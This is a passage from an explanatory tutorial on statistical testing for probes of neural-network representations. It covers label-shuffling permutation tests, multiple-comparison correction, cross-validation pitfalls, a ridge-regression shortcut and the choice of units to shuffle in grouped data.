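# Permutation tests and multiple-comparison correction when probing learned representations against many labels

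## Testing one representation against many measured quantities

A trained neural network turns each input, such as an image, a sentence or a medical recording, into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. Probing tests what information those numbers contain by checking whether a simple model can use them to predict a known fact about the input, called a label, such as the tense of a sentence or a patient's diagnosis. Researchers often run this check for dozens or hundreds of labels at once, so some predictions will look successful by chance. A permutation test estimates how high a score chance can produce by rerunning the analysis on shuffled labels. A multiple-comparison correction requires stronger evidence for each result as the number of tests grows.

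Large collections of such tests are now common. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 studies that probe language models, then built a benchmark of 208 datasets and ran it on 59 models. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 1,041 categories of later disease from a network's learned representations of overnight sleep recordings. They counted 130 categories as successes, requiring both a minimum score and statistical significance after correction. Their predictor was a small recurrent network, which is more flexible than the linear models used in most probing work, but the statistical problem is the same.

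### Representations, features and probes

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations. The *representation* of an input is the vector of activations a trained network produces for it at a chosen layer. A *feature* is one coordinate of that vector, or one unit of a transformed version of it. A *label* is any measured quantity the researcher wants to predict, whether a category such as a diagnosis or a continuous number such as age.

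A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a label from the representation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers at many points in a network: each one takes a reading and leaves the network unchanged. For an input with representation $h$ and a label with several classes, their probe computes

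$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that sum to one. For a continuous label the counterpart is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus an offset. Training the probe adjusts only these weights and offsets. The network itself stays frozen.

According to *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a linear probe tests a stronger claim than a flexible one, because a good score means that a flat boundary in the representation separates the classes, not merely that the information is present. A flexible probe may also score well because of what the probe itself learns. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov notes that the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network, and describes experiments by Hewitt and Liang in which nonlinear probes did well even on randomized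 labels, apparently by memorizing them. Linear probes did this much less.

In the invented example used throughout, a researcher has 200 inputs, a network that gives each one a 768-dimensional representation, and 100 labels for every input. The inputs might be brain scans of 200 people, with diagnoses and test scores as labels. These sizes are realistic. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common language-probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. Two hundred is at the low end of that range, but medical data are scarcer. About 40% of the studies reviewed in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* have fewer than 200 participants.

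### Scoring a probe on held-out data

In this example, a linear probe for a continuous label has 768 weights and is fitted to 200 inputs. With more weights than inputs, it can fit practically any labels exactly, including random ones, so its score on the training inputs is not evidence that the representation encodes the label. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* reports the same problem with canonical correlation analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of brain measures and the weighted sum of behavioural scores that correlate best with each other. With 50 participants, the average correlation was 1.00 on the training data and −0.03 on held-out participants.

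The usual remedy is *k-fold cross-validation*. With five folds, the researcher splits the 200 inputs into five groups of 40, fits the probe on 160 inputs, predicts the labels of the remaining 40, and repeats this until every group has been predicted. Each input then has a prediction from a probe that was not trained on it. When the dataset is very small, each group can be a single input. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) had 37 photographs of emeralds to grade, and fitted each probe on 36 of them to predict the grade of the one left out.

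Training and test data have to stay separate at every step, including any tuning of the probe. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports that, in simulations with pure noise, only procedures that pooled training and test data at some point scored above chance. Procedures that kept them strictly separate stayed at chance whatever the sample size.

A probe's *accuracy* is the share of its predictions that are correct. This is misleading when one class is much more common than the others. If 180 of the 200 people are healthy, a probe that always predicts "healthy" is 90% accurate. One remedy is to discard examples of the more common class until the classes are equal in size. Another is to use *macro-F1*, which takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted members that really belong to the class) and recall (the share of real members that the probe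 finds) for each class, and averages the results over the classes.

The *AUC* or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids choosing a cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probe output than a randomly chosen negative case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For continuous labels the standard score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

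where $y_i$ is the true value for input $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean. Despite the square in its name, a held-out $R^2$ can be negative. That happens whenever the probe predicts worse than the mean would, and in small samples it is normal: *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* found mostly negative test-set effect sizes there, while the estimates without cross-validation were at their largest.

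Cross-validation removes the bias that comes from scoring a probe on its own training data, but the accuracy estimate is still noisy. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on large independent test sets and found errors of about ten percentage points in either direction at 100 samples. With that few samples, a probe's score of 60% on a balanced yes-or-no label may reflect real information in the representation or only chance.

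### P-values, false positives and power

A significance test measures how surprising a probe's score would be under the *null hypothesis* that the representation has no association with the label. The *p-value* is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation are true.

Suppose the probe for one balanced yes-or-no label gets 116 of the 200 inputs right, or 58%. If coin tosses had decided the answers, 116 or more would be right about 1.4% of the time, a p-value of 0.014. Varoquaux warns that this calculation is too optimistic for cross-validated scores because the predictions are not independent. A permutation test instead compares the probe's score with scores from the same analysis on shuffled labels.

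A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.014, for example, does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.4% chance of being true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this mistake first among 25 misreadings. The paper also distinguishes the p-value, which is calculated from the data, from the *significance level*, a cut-off that the researcher fixes beforehand, usually 0.05. A result is significant if its p-value is at or below the cut-off, and a significant result is a *false positive* if the null hypothesis is true.

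*Power* is the probability that a test detects an association that exists. It rises with the number of inputs and the strength of the association, and Zhu and colleagues treat 0.8 as the usual minimum for a reliable probing comparison. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of the same real effect each have power 0.8, both will reach significance only 64% of the time, and exactly one will 32% of the time. Two lists of significant labels can therefore differ this much even if neither analysis contains an error.

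Now run all 100 probes, and suppose that the representation has no association with any of the labels. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so on average 100 × 0.05 = 5 labels come out significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 100 avoid a false positive is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

or 99.4%. A researcher in this position is almost certain to have something to report.

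Real labels are rarely independent. Depression and anxiety scores, for example, tend to rise together. Dependence doesn't change the average of five false positives per study, but it tends to concentrate them in fewer studies. In the extreme case where all 100 labels are copies of one another, 95 studies in 100 would find no significant labels and the other five would each find 100.

False positives still occur when some associations are real. If 100 labels are each tested at the 0.05 level, ten are truly associated with the representation, and the tests detect a true association with power 0.6, the researcher can expect six true findings and 4.5 false ones, and the list of significant labels does not show which are which.

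### How the number of tests grows

This researcher would run at least 100 tests. Most networks have many layers, and trying more than one layer, kind of probe, or way of compressing the representation before fitting a probe adds more tests. Some researchers also test features one at a time. The table assumes a network with 12 layers, a cut-off of 0.05 and no real associations.

| Analysis of the 100 labels | Tests | Expected false positives |
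|---|---|---|
| One layer, one kind of probe | 100 | 5 |
| All 12 layers | 1,200 | 60 |
| 12 layers, 2 kinds of probe | 2,400 | 120 |
| 12 layers, 2 kinds of probe, 3 reductions | 7,200 | 360 |
| Each of 768 coordinates alone, one layer | 76,800 | 3,840 |
| Each of 6,144 sparse-autoencoder units alone, one layer | 614,400 | 30,720 |

Published studies use grids of these sizes. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) took three readings per layer in five language models, giving 96, 180 or 192 places per model to test a single label. The last row of the table uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a larger set of units with few active at once. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained these with 6,144 or 8,192 units per layer. According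 to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), correlating such units with labels one at a time "suffers critically from multiple testing issues".

Researchers also have some choice over how many labels they test. Thapa and colleagues began with 1,868 disease categories and dropped those with a prevalence below 1.5%. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) kept the 221 of 1,692 conditions that had at least 50 positive scans in the test data. Both filters select conditions by how common they are. If researchers instead dropped labels because their probes scored badly, the correction would still have to count those tests, since each could have produced a false positive.

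The same goes for a researcher who searches the whole grid and reports only its best cell. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) retrained probes in four language models and four styles of medical text after shuffling the labels to remove any real signal. The AUC averaged over all layers was 0.488, about chance, but the best layer reached as high as 0.622 in one of the sixteen combinations of model and style.

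Varoquaux ran a similar test that varied the analysis settings. He altered the labels of a brain-scan dataset so that prediction should have been impossible, then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 scanning sessions, the accuracies were between 44% and 52%. With only four sessions, at least one variant reached 71%.

The kind of probe can determine whether a result is significant on real labels as well. Hackett and colleagues used four kinds of probe on the same 37 photographs to test one image network, trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The two linear probes gave p-values of 0.053 and 0.209, and two methods built from many decision trees gave 0.023 and 0.018, so only the tree results are significant at the 0.05 level. I would not read much into the 0.023, because the same method scored an AUC of 0.689 on vectors of 768 random numbers, compared with 0.713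 on the network's representation.

### Shuffling, correction and reduction

Three choices largely determine which of the 100 labels make the researcher's list. The first is what to shuffle. If the inputs come in groups, such as several scans from one patient, shuffling them individually can underestimate how strong an association chance can produce, and so let in labels that shuffling whole groups would keep out. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad divided exam subjects alphabetically into two arbitrary groups. They got a p-value of 0.0001 when they split and shuffled individual questions, and 0.228 when they split and shuffled whole subjects.

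Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers the significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common rule, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here 100, which gives a threshold of 0.0005. A label with a p-value of 0.01 is therefore significant without correction but not under Bonferroni.

Dimensionality reduction changes the information available to the probe. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026), for instance, describes compressing representations to 20 principal components, the directions of greatest variation, before fitting a classifier. In the running example, this would replace 768 numbers with 20, which can remove noise that hid an association or discard the direction that carried it. The number of components doesn't always affect the conclusion. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad tested whether activations predict a label better than the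 prompt text does. When they replaced 64 components with however many kept 95% of the variance, the result stayed non-significant in all five models.

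## The label-shuffling test for a single probe

To run a permutation test on a probe, the researcher randomly shuffles the labels among the inputs many times, leaving the representations unchanged, and reruns the whole analysis after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks the link between each input and its label but preserves the number of inputs, the size of each class and the correlations among the 768 coordinates. The shuffled scores therefore come from data just as small and high-dimensional as the real data.

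In 2003 Golland and Fischl used the method to test classifiers of medical scans, where the data have very many dimensions and there are few training examples. By 2010, when Ojala and Garriga published *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, computational biologists were using it extensively to check whether a classifier had found real class structure in their data.

### The procedure

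One yes-or-no label in the running example is a diagnosis that 100 of the 200 people have. The researcher scores the probe for this label by AUC with five-fold cross-validation, and tunes a *penalty*, a setting that keeps the probe's weights small. The test has five steps.

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels and record the score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Put the 200 labels in a random order, so that each person gets a label drawn from the same pool of 100 yeses and 100 noes.
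3. Run the whole analysis again on the shuffled labels, from building the folds and tuning the penalty to fitting and scoring the probe. Record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ shuffled scores, $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as large as the observed one, call this number $c$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{B + 1}$$

Suppose the real labels give an AUC of 0.61, and 12 of 999 shuffles give 0.61 or more. Then $p = (1 + 12)/(999 + 1) = 0.013$. Taken alone, the diagnosis is significant at the 0.05 level. It would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 labels, which lowers the threshold to 0.0005. No label could meet that threshold with 999 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

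Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, applied this procedure to language models. The data were 636 short sentences, each labeled with a score from −5 to 5 for the state of mind it expresses and with one of seven ordered categories. Zhao fitted linear probes to five representations and averaged the probes' scores over 20 random splits into training and test sentences. Zhao then shuffled the labels 200 times, refitting the probes on the same 20 splits after each shuffle. No shuffled score reached the observed one for either label in any representation, so all ten p-values were 1/201, or 0.00498.

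For one of the five models, Zhao had picked the layer in a preliminary sweep that used the labels, and the test did not repeat this sweep on the shuffled labels. That could matter for a weak result, but here the observed $R^2$ was 0.778 and the shuffled scores were concentrated near chance.

### Why the test works for any score

The test assumes exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis, reordering the labels does not change their joint distribution with the data. If the diagnosis is unrelated to the representation and the 200 people are drawn independently from one population, the real dataset is as likely as the same dataset with its labels in any other order. Dependence between inputs, such as several scans from one patient, can violate this assumption.

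Now consider all 1,000 orders of the labels in the worked case, the real one and the 999 shuffled ones. Under the null hypothesis nothing marks out the real order, so its score is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. The chance that it lands among the top 13 of 1,000 is 1.3%, which is the p-value. Ties can only make the test more cautious, because the formula counts a shuffled score equal to the observed one against the label. For every cut-off $\alpha$, therefore,

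$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

when the null hypothesis is true. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves this for shuffles drawn at random, as they are in practice.

The same argument applies to any score, including AUC, macro-F1 and $R^2$, and the researcher does not need to know the score's distribution. The one condition, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states it, is to fix the scoring function before looking at the data. A researcher who computes accuracy, AUC and macro-F1 and reports whichever looks best has in effect used a fourth score, the best of the three, and has to take the best of the three after every shuffle too.

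A label-shuffling test is valid even if its score is badly biased. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) compares tests based on cross-validated accuracy with tests based on training accuracy. The bias in training accuracy is also present in every shuffled score, so it cancels out of the comparison.

A valid permutation test can still have no power. An unpenalized linear probe with 768 weights can fit any 200 training labels, so its training accuracy is 100% on the real labels and on all 999 shuffles, giving $p = (1 + 999)/1000 = 1$. The test therefore never rejects the null hypothesis, even when an association exists. Held-out scores are useful because they differ between real and shuffled labels when there is an association.

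### Why the formula adds 1

Some software leaves out the 1 and reports $c/B$, the share of shuffled scores that reach the observed one. This makes little difference in the worked case, where 12/999 is 0.012. But if no shuffled score reaches the observed one, the software reports a p-value of exactly zero. Even a test that tried every order of the labels could not give zero, because the real order is one of them.

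Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the plain share is not a valid p-value even though it is an unbiased estimate. Let $p_\infty$ be the share that infinitely many shuffles would give. If the null hypothesis is true and the score is continuous, $p_\infty$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given $p_\infty$, the count $c$ follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over all values of $p_\infty$ gives the probability of each count:

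$$P(c) = \int_0^1 \binom{B}{c} p_\infty^{\,c} (1 - p_\infty)^{B - c} \, dp_\infty = \frac{1}{B + 1}$$

Every count from 0 to $B$ is equally likely, so the probability of a count of $c$ or lower is $(c+1)/(B+1)$, the formula in step 5.

The same result shows how many false positives the plain share produces. A test that rejects whenever $c/B \le \alpha$ has a false-positive rate of

$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B + 1}$$

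where the brackets mean rounding down. At the 0.05 level this is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000, so for a single label and many shuffles the error is negligible. It becomes serious at strict thresholds. With 1,000 shuffles and the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005, the rate is 1/1001, twice what it should be.

The problem gets worse as the number of tests grows. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and no gene has any real effect. About 30 genes still get a p-value of zero, which stays significant under any correction. Testing each of 768 coordinates against each of 100 labels, with 999 shuffles per test, would produce about 77 such zeros if there were no real effects.

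*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains the added 1 by counting the original order as one of the shuffles, which makes the formula a plain share again. The observed score can be pooled with the shuffled ones because a p-value is a probability under the null hypothesis, where they all have the same distribution. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) describes an objection to this pooling by the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso, who point out that the observed score has a different distribution whenever the association is real, but Brainder also considers the version with the added 1 the right one for practical work.

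The formula is still slightly too cautious when shuffles are drawn independently, because a shuffle may repeat another or reproduce the original order. Phipson and Smyth found that the formula overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2% when only about 1,000 distinct scores are possible. With 100 yeses and 100 noes, there are about $9 \times 10^{58}$ distinct orders, so the error is negligible.

### What has to be repeated after each shuffle

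The test's validity depends on computing the observed score and the shuffled-label scores with the same procedure. Any step that uses the labels therefore has to run again after every shuffle.

Building the folds is often such a step. Many researchers use *stratified* folds, which have the same mix of classes as the whole dataset, so each group of 40 people would contain 20 with the diagnosis. After a shuffle, the old groups might contain 16 or 25. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* reports that brain imaging researchers usually rebuild the folds after each shuffle for this reason. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) likewise includes building stratified folds in the procedure. An equivalent method that takes less computation is to shuffle the representations and leave every label in its fold, which keeps the folds balanced. Folds drawn without looking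 at the labels, like Zhao's 20 splits, can stay the same throughout.

Tuning and selection also need to be repeated for each shuffle. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* tested this on Depresjon, a dataset of activity recordings from people with and without depression. Using identical shuffles, it compared a null distribution that kept the selected settings fixed with one that repeated the selection each time. Repeating the selection raised the average shuffled score by 0.044 and the threshold for significance at the 0.05 level from 0.676 to 0.715, so a score of 0.70 would have been significant only with the settings fixed. Selecting features before shuffling causes a similar problem. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* avoids it by shuffling the diagnoses 1,000 times and rerunning the whole analysis, including feature selection, after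 each shuffle.

The requirement extends to quantities that look like constants. To detect whether a benchmark had leaked into a language model's training data, Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, trained probes to tell the benchmark's questions from comparable ones that the model had presumably never seen. Braun computed the score by subtracting a baseline, estimated by splitting the unseen questions into two groups, and kept that baseline fixed across shuffles. But when Braun re-estimated the baseline with other random splits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. Once the null distribution included that variation, the paper's only significant p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

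### Formulas and why they are too narrow

Refitting a probe a thousand times takes computing time, and formulas for the null distribution already exist. For accuracy there is the binomial distribution, the coin-tossing calculation. For AUC, the null distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. With 100 of each, $\sigma_0$ is 0.041. The AUC of 0.61 in the worked case lies 2.7 standard deviations above 0.5, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.004. The shuffles gave 0.013.

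The formula is correct for a probe trained on one set of inputs and tested on another. It treats the probe's outputs as fixed numbers that are unrelated to the test labels under the null hypothesis. Cross-validation breaks this assumption because each input is used for testing in one round and for training in the others.

Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, have very similar representations and are in different folds. When the probe predicts Ann's diagnosis, Ben's is in the training data and pulls the prediction towards his own, and vice versa. This makes both predictions more accurate if they have the same diagnosis and less accurate if they don't. The two predictions therefore tend to be right or wrong together, so the score varies more from one random labelling to the next than it would if each prediction were right or wrong independently.

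Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail*, measured how much this matters. They used logistic regression, the standard linear probe for yes-or-no labels, to look for information about gender, race, religion and age in six language models. To check their significance test, they replaced the models' representations with random noise, so that every detection was a false positive, and ran the complete analysis up to 1,000 times in each of 12 settings. Each run repeated five-fold cross-validation with five different random splits and averaged the five AUCs.

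They compared three ways to calculate the standard deviation of that average. The first treats the five AUCs as independent measurements and divides $\sigma_0$ by $\sqrt{5}$. The second uses $\sigma_0$ unchanged, and the third multiplies it by 1.4. The table gives the false-positive rates at a nominal level of 0.05 in five of the settings.

| Features | Inputs | Actual standard deviation, relative to $\sigma_0$ | False positives with $\sigma_0/\sqrt{5}$ | With $\sigma_0$ | With $1.4\,\sigma_0$ |
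|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100 | 1.20 | 0.316 | 0.110 | 0.041 |
| 64 | 300 | 1.22 | 0.271 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| 64 | 680 | 1.24 | 0.263 | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| 768 | 300 | 1.31 | 0.278 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 64 | 1,000, with duplicates | 1.92 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.120 |

Treating the splits as independent gave false-positive rates of 0.22 to 0.37 across the settings, four to seven times the nominal rate. The 0.37 comes from the setting in the last row, which Hai and Li deliberately broke by drawing 1,000 inputs from a pool of only 680. Without it, the highest rate is 0.316. Averaging over five splits of the same 200 people reduces the variation due to how they were split, but not the variation due to which people were sampled. In the running example, dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ shrinks the standard deviation from 0.041 to 0.018, and an AUC of 0.55 then gets a p-value of 0.003. With a realistic standard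 deviation of about 0.049, the p-value is about 0.15.

Using $\sigma_0$ unchanged was much better, but the false-positive rate was still too high, at 0.067 to 0.110 in the settings without duplicates. On noise, the probes scored at about chance on average, with a mean AUC within 0.007 of 0.5 in every setting, but the spread of their scores was 1.17 to 1.31 times what the formula gives. Multiplying $\sigma_0$ by 1.4 lowered the false-positive rate to between 0.017 and 0.041.

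The wider null changed some of Hai and Li's results on real language models but none of their main ones. In one experiment, they varied the share of sentences that mention a demographic group and tested 216 combinations of model, attribute and share. Of these, 176 were significant with $\sigma_0$ and 162 with $1.4\,\sigma_0$. The 14 that lost significance all had at most 10% of sentences mentioning a group, where the signal was weakest.

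However, the multiplier of 1.4 is ad hoc. Hai and Li chose it to cover the largest excess they had measured, with some margin, so it reduces power wherever the true excess is smaller. It also failed when the data contained duplicates. A better general formula is unlikely. *A Link between Coding Theory and Cross-Validation with Applications* (2021) points out that the null distribution of a cross-validated AUC often depends on both the sample and the learning algorithm, and has to be recalculated for each. In *Spatiotemporal dynamics in human visual cortex rapidly encode the emotional content* (2018), a study of brain responses to faces, Dima, Perry and colleagues prefer permutation tests to binomial ones for a related reason, which is that cross-validated accuracies can have a skewed distribution when there are few observations.

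A full refit after each shuffle needs no multiplier, because the shuffled scores already have the extra spread. Ann's shuffled label helps train the probe that predicts Ben's, and vice versa, just as in the original analysis. If the observed score is an average over five splits, the researcher also averages over five splits after every shuffle. This also accounts for the dependence between the splits.

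### Cheaper variants

A faster version of the test keeps the cross-validated predictions and shuffles only the labels they are compared with. It takes almost no computation because no probe is retrained, but it treats the predictions as fixed, as the formula does. For AUC it therefore reproduces $\sigma_0$ exactly and gives the same excess of false positives. This version is also a permutation test, and a paper's methods section may describe it in nearly the same words as the full version.

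Keeping the probe fixed and shuffling the labels of a separate test set is valid, but it tests only whether that particular probe beats chance. As *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains, retraining after each shuffle tests whether any classifier that beats chance can be learned. Researchers studying a representation usually want to know the latter.

Braun compared shuffling the labels and refitting the probe with a bootstrap, which keeps the probe fixed and resamples the test items to estimate the uncertainty of a score. On simulated data with no real effect, the bootstrap gave false positives 3.0% to 8.7% of the time, and shuffling with a refit gave them 2.0% to 2.5% of the time. Theory predicts a higher rate for the bootstrap, but Braun ran only 40 to 60 simulations per setting, so each percentage is based on only a few false positives.

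Other researchers shuffle only the training labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-format attentional template during preparation in human visual cortex*, did this 1,000 times for each person and brain region. They tested whether brain activity reveals which of two line orientations a person is preparing to see. In one analysis, they trained a classifier on scans of people looking at the lines and tested it on scans of people preparing for them. Shuffling only the training labels is valid here because the two sets of scans are separate. Each shuffle is one of the possible reorderings of all the labels, so exchangeability applies to it.

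The argument does not apply to another analysis, in which they cross-validated within the preparation scans. Each scan is used for training in some rounds and for testing in another, so it has a shuffled label during training and its real label during testing. No single reordering of the labels would produce such a score. The link between Ann's prediction and Ben's also disappears, which tends to make the null distribution too narrow.

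The variant that takes the least compute is a single shuffle. Braun requires one as a control, in which the researcher replaces the labels with random ones, reruns everything, and checks whether the probe still appears to find something. If it does, information is leaking from the test data into training, usually through the way the researcher scaled the features or built the folds. Zhao used shuffled labels similarly, to show that a drop in $R^2$ was not a side effect of deleting just any direction. Removing the direction that a probe had learned from the real scores cut $R^2$ from 0.791 to 0.499 in one representation, whereas removing a direction learned from shuffled scores left it at 0.789.

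A single shuffle can reveal a gross error, but it does not give a usable p-value. One shuffled score roughly estimates chance performance but doesn't show how much chance scores vary. With $B = 1$, the formula in step 5 can only return 0.5 or 1.

To check the significance test itself, a researcher has to run the whole test repeatedly on data with no effect. Braun recommends doing this 20 times, each time splitting the control items at random into two halves and testing whether a probe can tell the halves apart. If the test works, the 20 p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

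### A shortcut for ridge probes

The full test takes a lot of computation, mainly because it refits the probe for every shuffle and fold. With 999 shuffles and five folds, one label takes 4,995 extra fits, and 100 labels take about half a million, before any tuning. Braun shows that nearly all of this computation is unnecessary for one common kind of linear probe.

*Ridge regression* chooses the weights $w$ that minimize the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights:

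$$\|Xw - y\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Here $X$ contains the representations of the training inputs, one per row, $y$ contains their labels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A yes-or-no label becomes +1 or −1. The solution is

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The labels appear only once, at the end, and everything in front of them depends on the representations alone. The prediction for a new input is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that stay the same whatever the labels are.

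In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher can work out these weights once for each fold and collect them in a matrix $\Pi$ with 200 rows and 200 columns. The entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the weight of person $j$'s label in the prediction for person $i$. It is zero when the two are in the same fold, because $j$'s label was then not in the training data. All 200 held-out predictions follow from one multiplication:

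$$\hat{u} = \Pi y$$

For shuffled labels $y^{(b)}$, the predictions are $\Pi y^{(b)}$, exactly those a newly fitted probe would make. Each shuffle requires 200 × 200 = 40,000 multiplications plus the calculation of the score. The same matrix works for all 100 labels, so five fits replace half a million. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 2,000 items and 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

The matrix also shows how far wrong a formula can go. Take a simple score, the sum of each prediction times its true label, $\sum_i y_i \hat{u}_i$, and suppose the labels are independent coin tosses between +1 and −1. The variance of the score is then

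$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}^2 + \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\Pi_{ji}$$

On average, a formula that treats the predictions as fixed includes only the first term. The second term combines Ann's effect on Ben with Ben's effect on Ann. It is usually positive, because both weights depend on how similar the two representations are, and it is never larger than the first. The true standard deviation is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times the formula's. This limit does not strictly apply to Hai and Li's results, because they used logistic probes and AUC, but the factors they measured without duplicates, 1.17 to 1.31, are below it.

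The shortcut works only if the researcher sets the folds and the penalty without using the labels. Stratified folds and a penalty tuned for the best predictions both depend on the labels, so either would make the matrix change with every shuffle. Braun's description leaves this unclear, because the penalty comes from an inner split of the training data, a step that normally uses the labels, yet the matrix is supposed to be independent of them. The researcher can either fix the penalty in advance or compute the matrices, including those for the inner splits, for perhaps ten candidate penalties and repeat the choice after each shuffle. The second option takes more computation but still requires only multiplication.

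Logistic probes do not allow the shortcut. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the weights of a penalized logistic probe have to satisfy

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - \sigma(w^\top x_i)\big)\, x_i = \lambda w$$

where $x_i$ is the representation of input $i$ and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The unknown weights appear inside $\sigma$ as well as on the right, so no fixed matrix turns labels into weights. The computer has to search for the solution step by step, and the influence of each training input on the result changes with the labels. Every shuffle needs a new search in every fold.

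A researcher with many labels can accept the longer computing time of logistic probes or use ridge regression for yes-or-no labels too, as Braun does. Braun expects the two kinds of probe to rank a network's layers similarly in most cases, but lists this as something still to check. The same kind of probe must produce both the observed score and the shuffled ones. Comparing a logistic probe's AUC with a null distribution from ridge probes would save time, but the test would lose its guarantee because the scores would no longer come from the same procedure.

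## Which units can be shuffled

When each person contributes one input, as in the running example, shuffling individual labels is usually correct. Many datasets have several rows per person, document or task. In those datasets, the unit to shuffle is whatever received its label independently of the others. If a doctor diagnosed each participant once and the researcher copied the diagnosis onto every recording, the unit is the participant. If annotators gave each document a topic and the probe reads single sentences, the unit is the document.

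### Ten participants with twenty recordings each

Suppose the 200 inputs are 20 recordings from each of ten participants, five of whom have a diagnosis. The researcher holds out whole participants, so the probe never trains on a person it is tested on. Recordings from one person resemble one another, so assume for simplicity that the probe gives all 20 the same prediction. If it classifies seven participants correctly, it gets 140 of the 200 recordings right, or 70%.

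If the representation has no association with the diagnosis, the probe has roughly a 50% chance of classifying each participant correctly. It would then get seven or more out of ten right about 17% of the time, so the result is unremarkable.

Shuffling the 200 rows individually makes the 70% accuracy look extraordinary. After a shuffle, each participant has about ten recordings labeled yes and ten labeled no, so predicting the same label for all of them is right about half the time. The shuffled accuracies therefore stay close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. None of 999 shuffles will reach 70%, so the p-value is 0.001. Exchangeability fails because a participant's 20 labels always agree in the real data but almost never do after shuffling.

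More generally, take $n$ participants with $m$ recordings each, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the correctness of two predictions for the same participant. At chance level, the variance of the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{4nm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

Shuffling rows reproduces only the factor in front of the bracket. With 20 recordings per person and $\rho = 1$, as in the example, the true standard deviation is 4.5 times the one estimated by shuffling. With $\rho = 0.1$, it is still 1.7 times as large, which raises the false-positive rate at the 0.05 level to about 17%. For a given $\rho$, collecting more recordings per person makes this underestimate worse.

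### Splitting and shuffling by the same unit

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad show the problem in a language model, OLMo 3 7B. They took 100 questions from each of 16 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and split the subjects alphabetically into two groups of eight. A sound test should usually find nothing in such a grouping.

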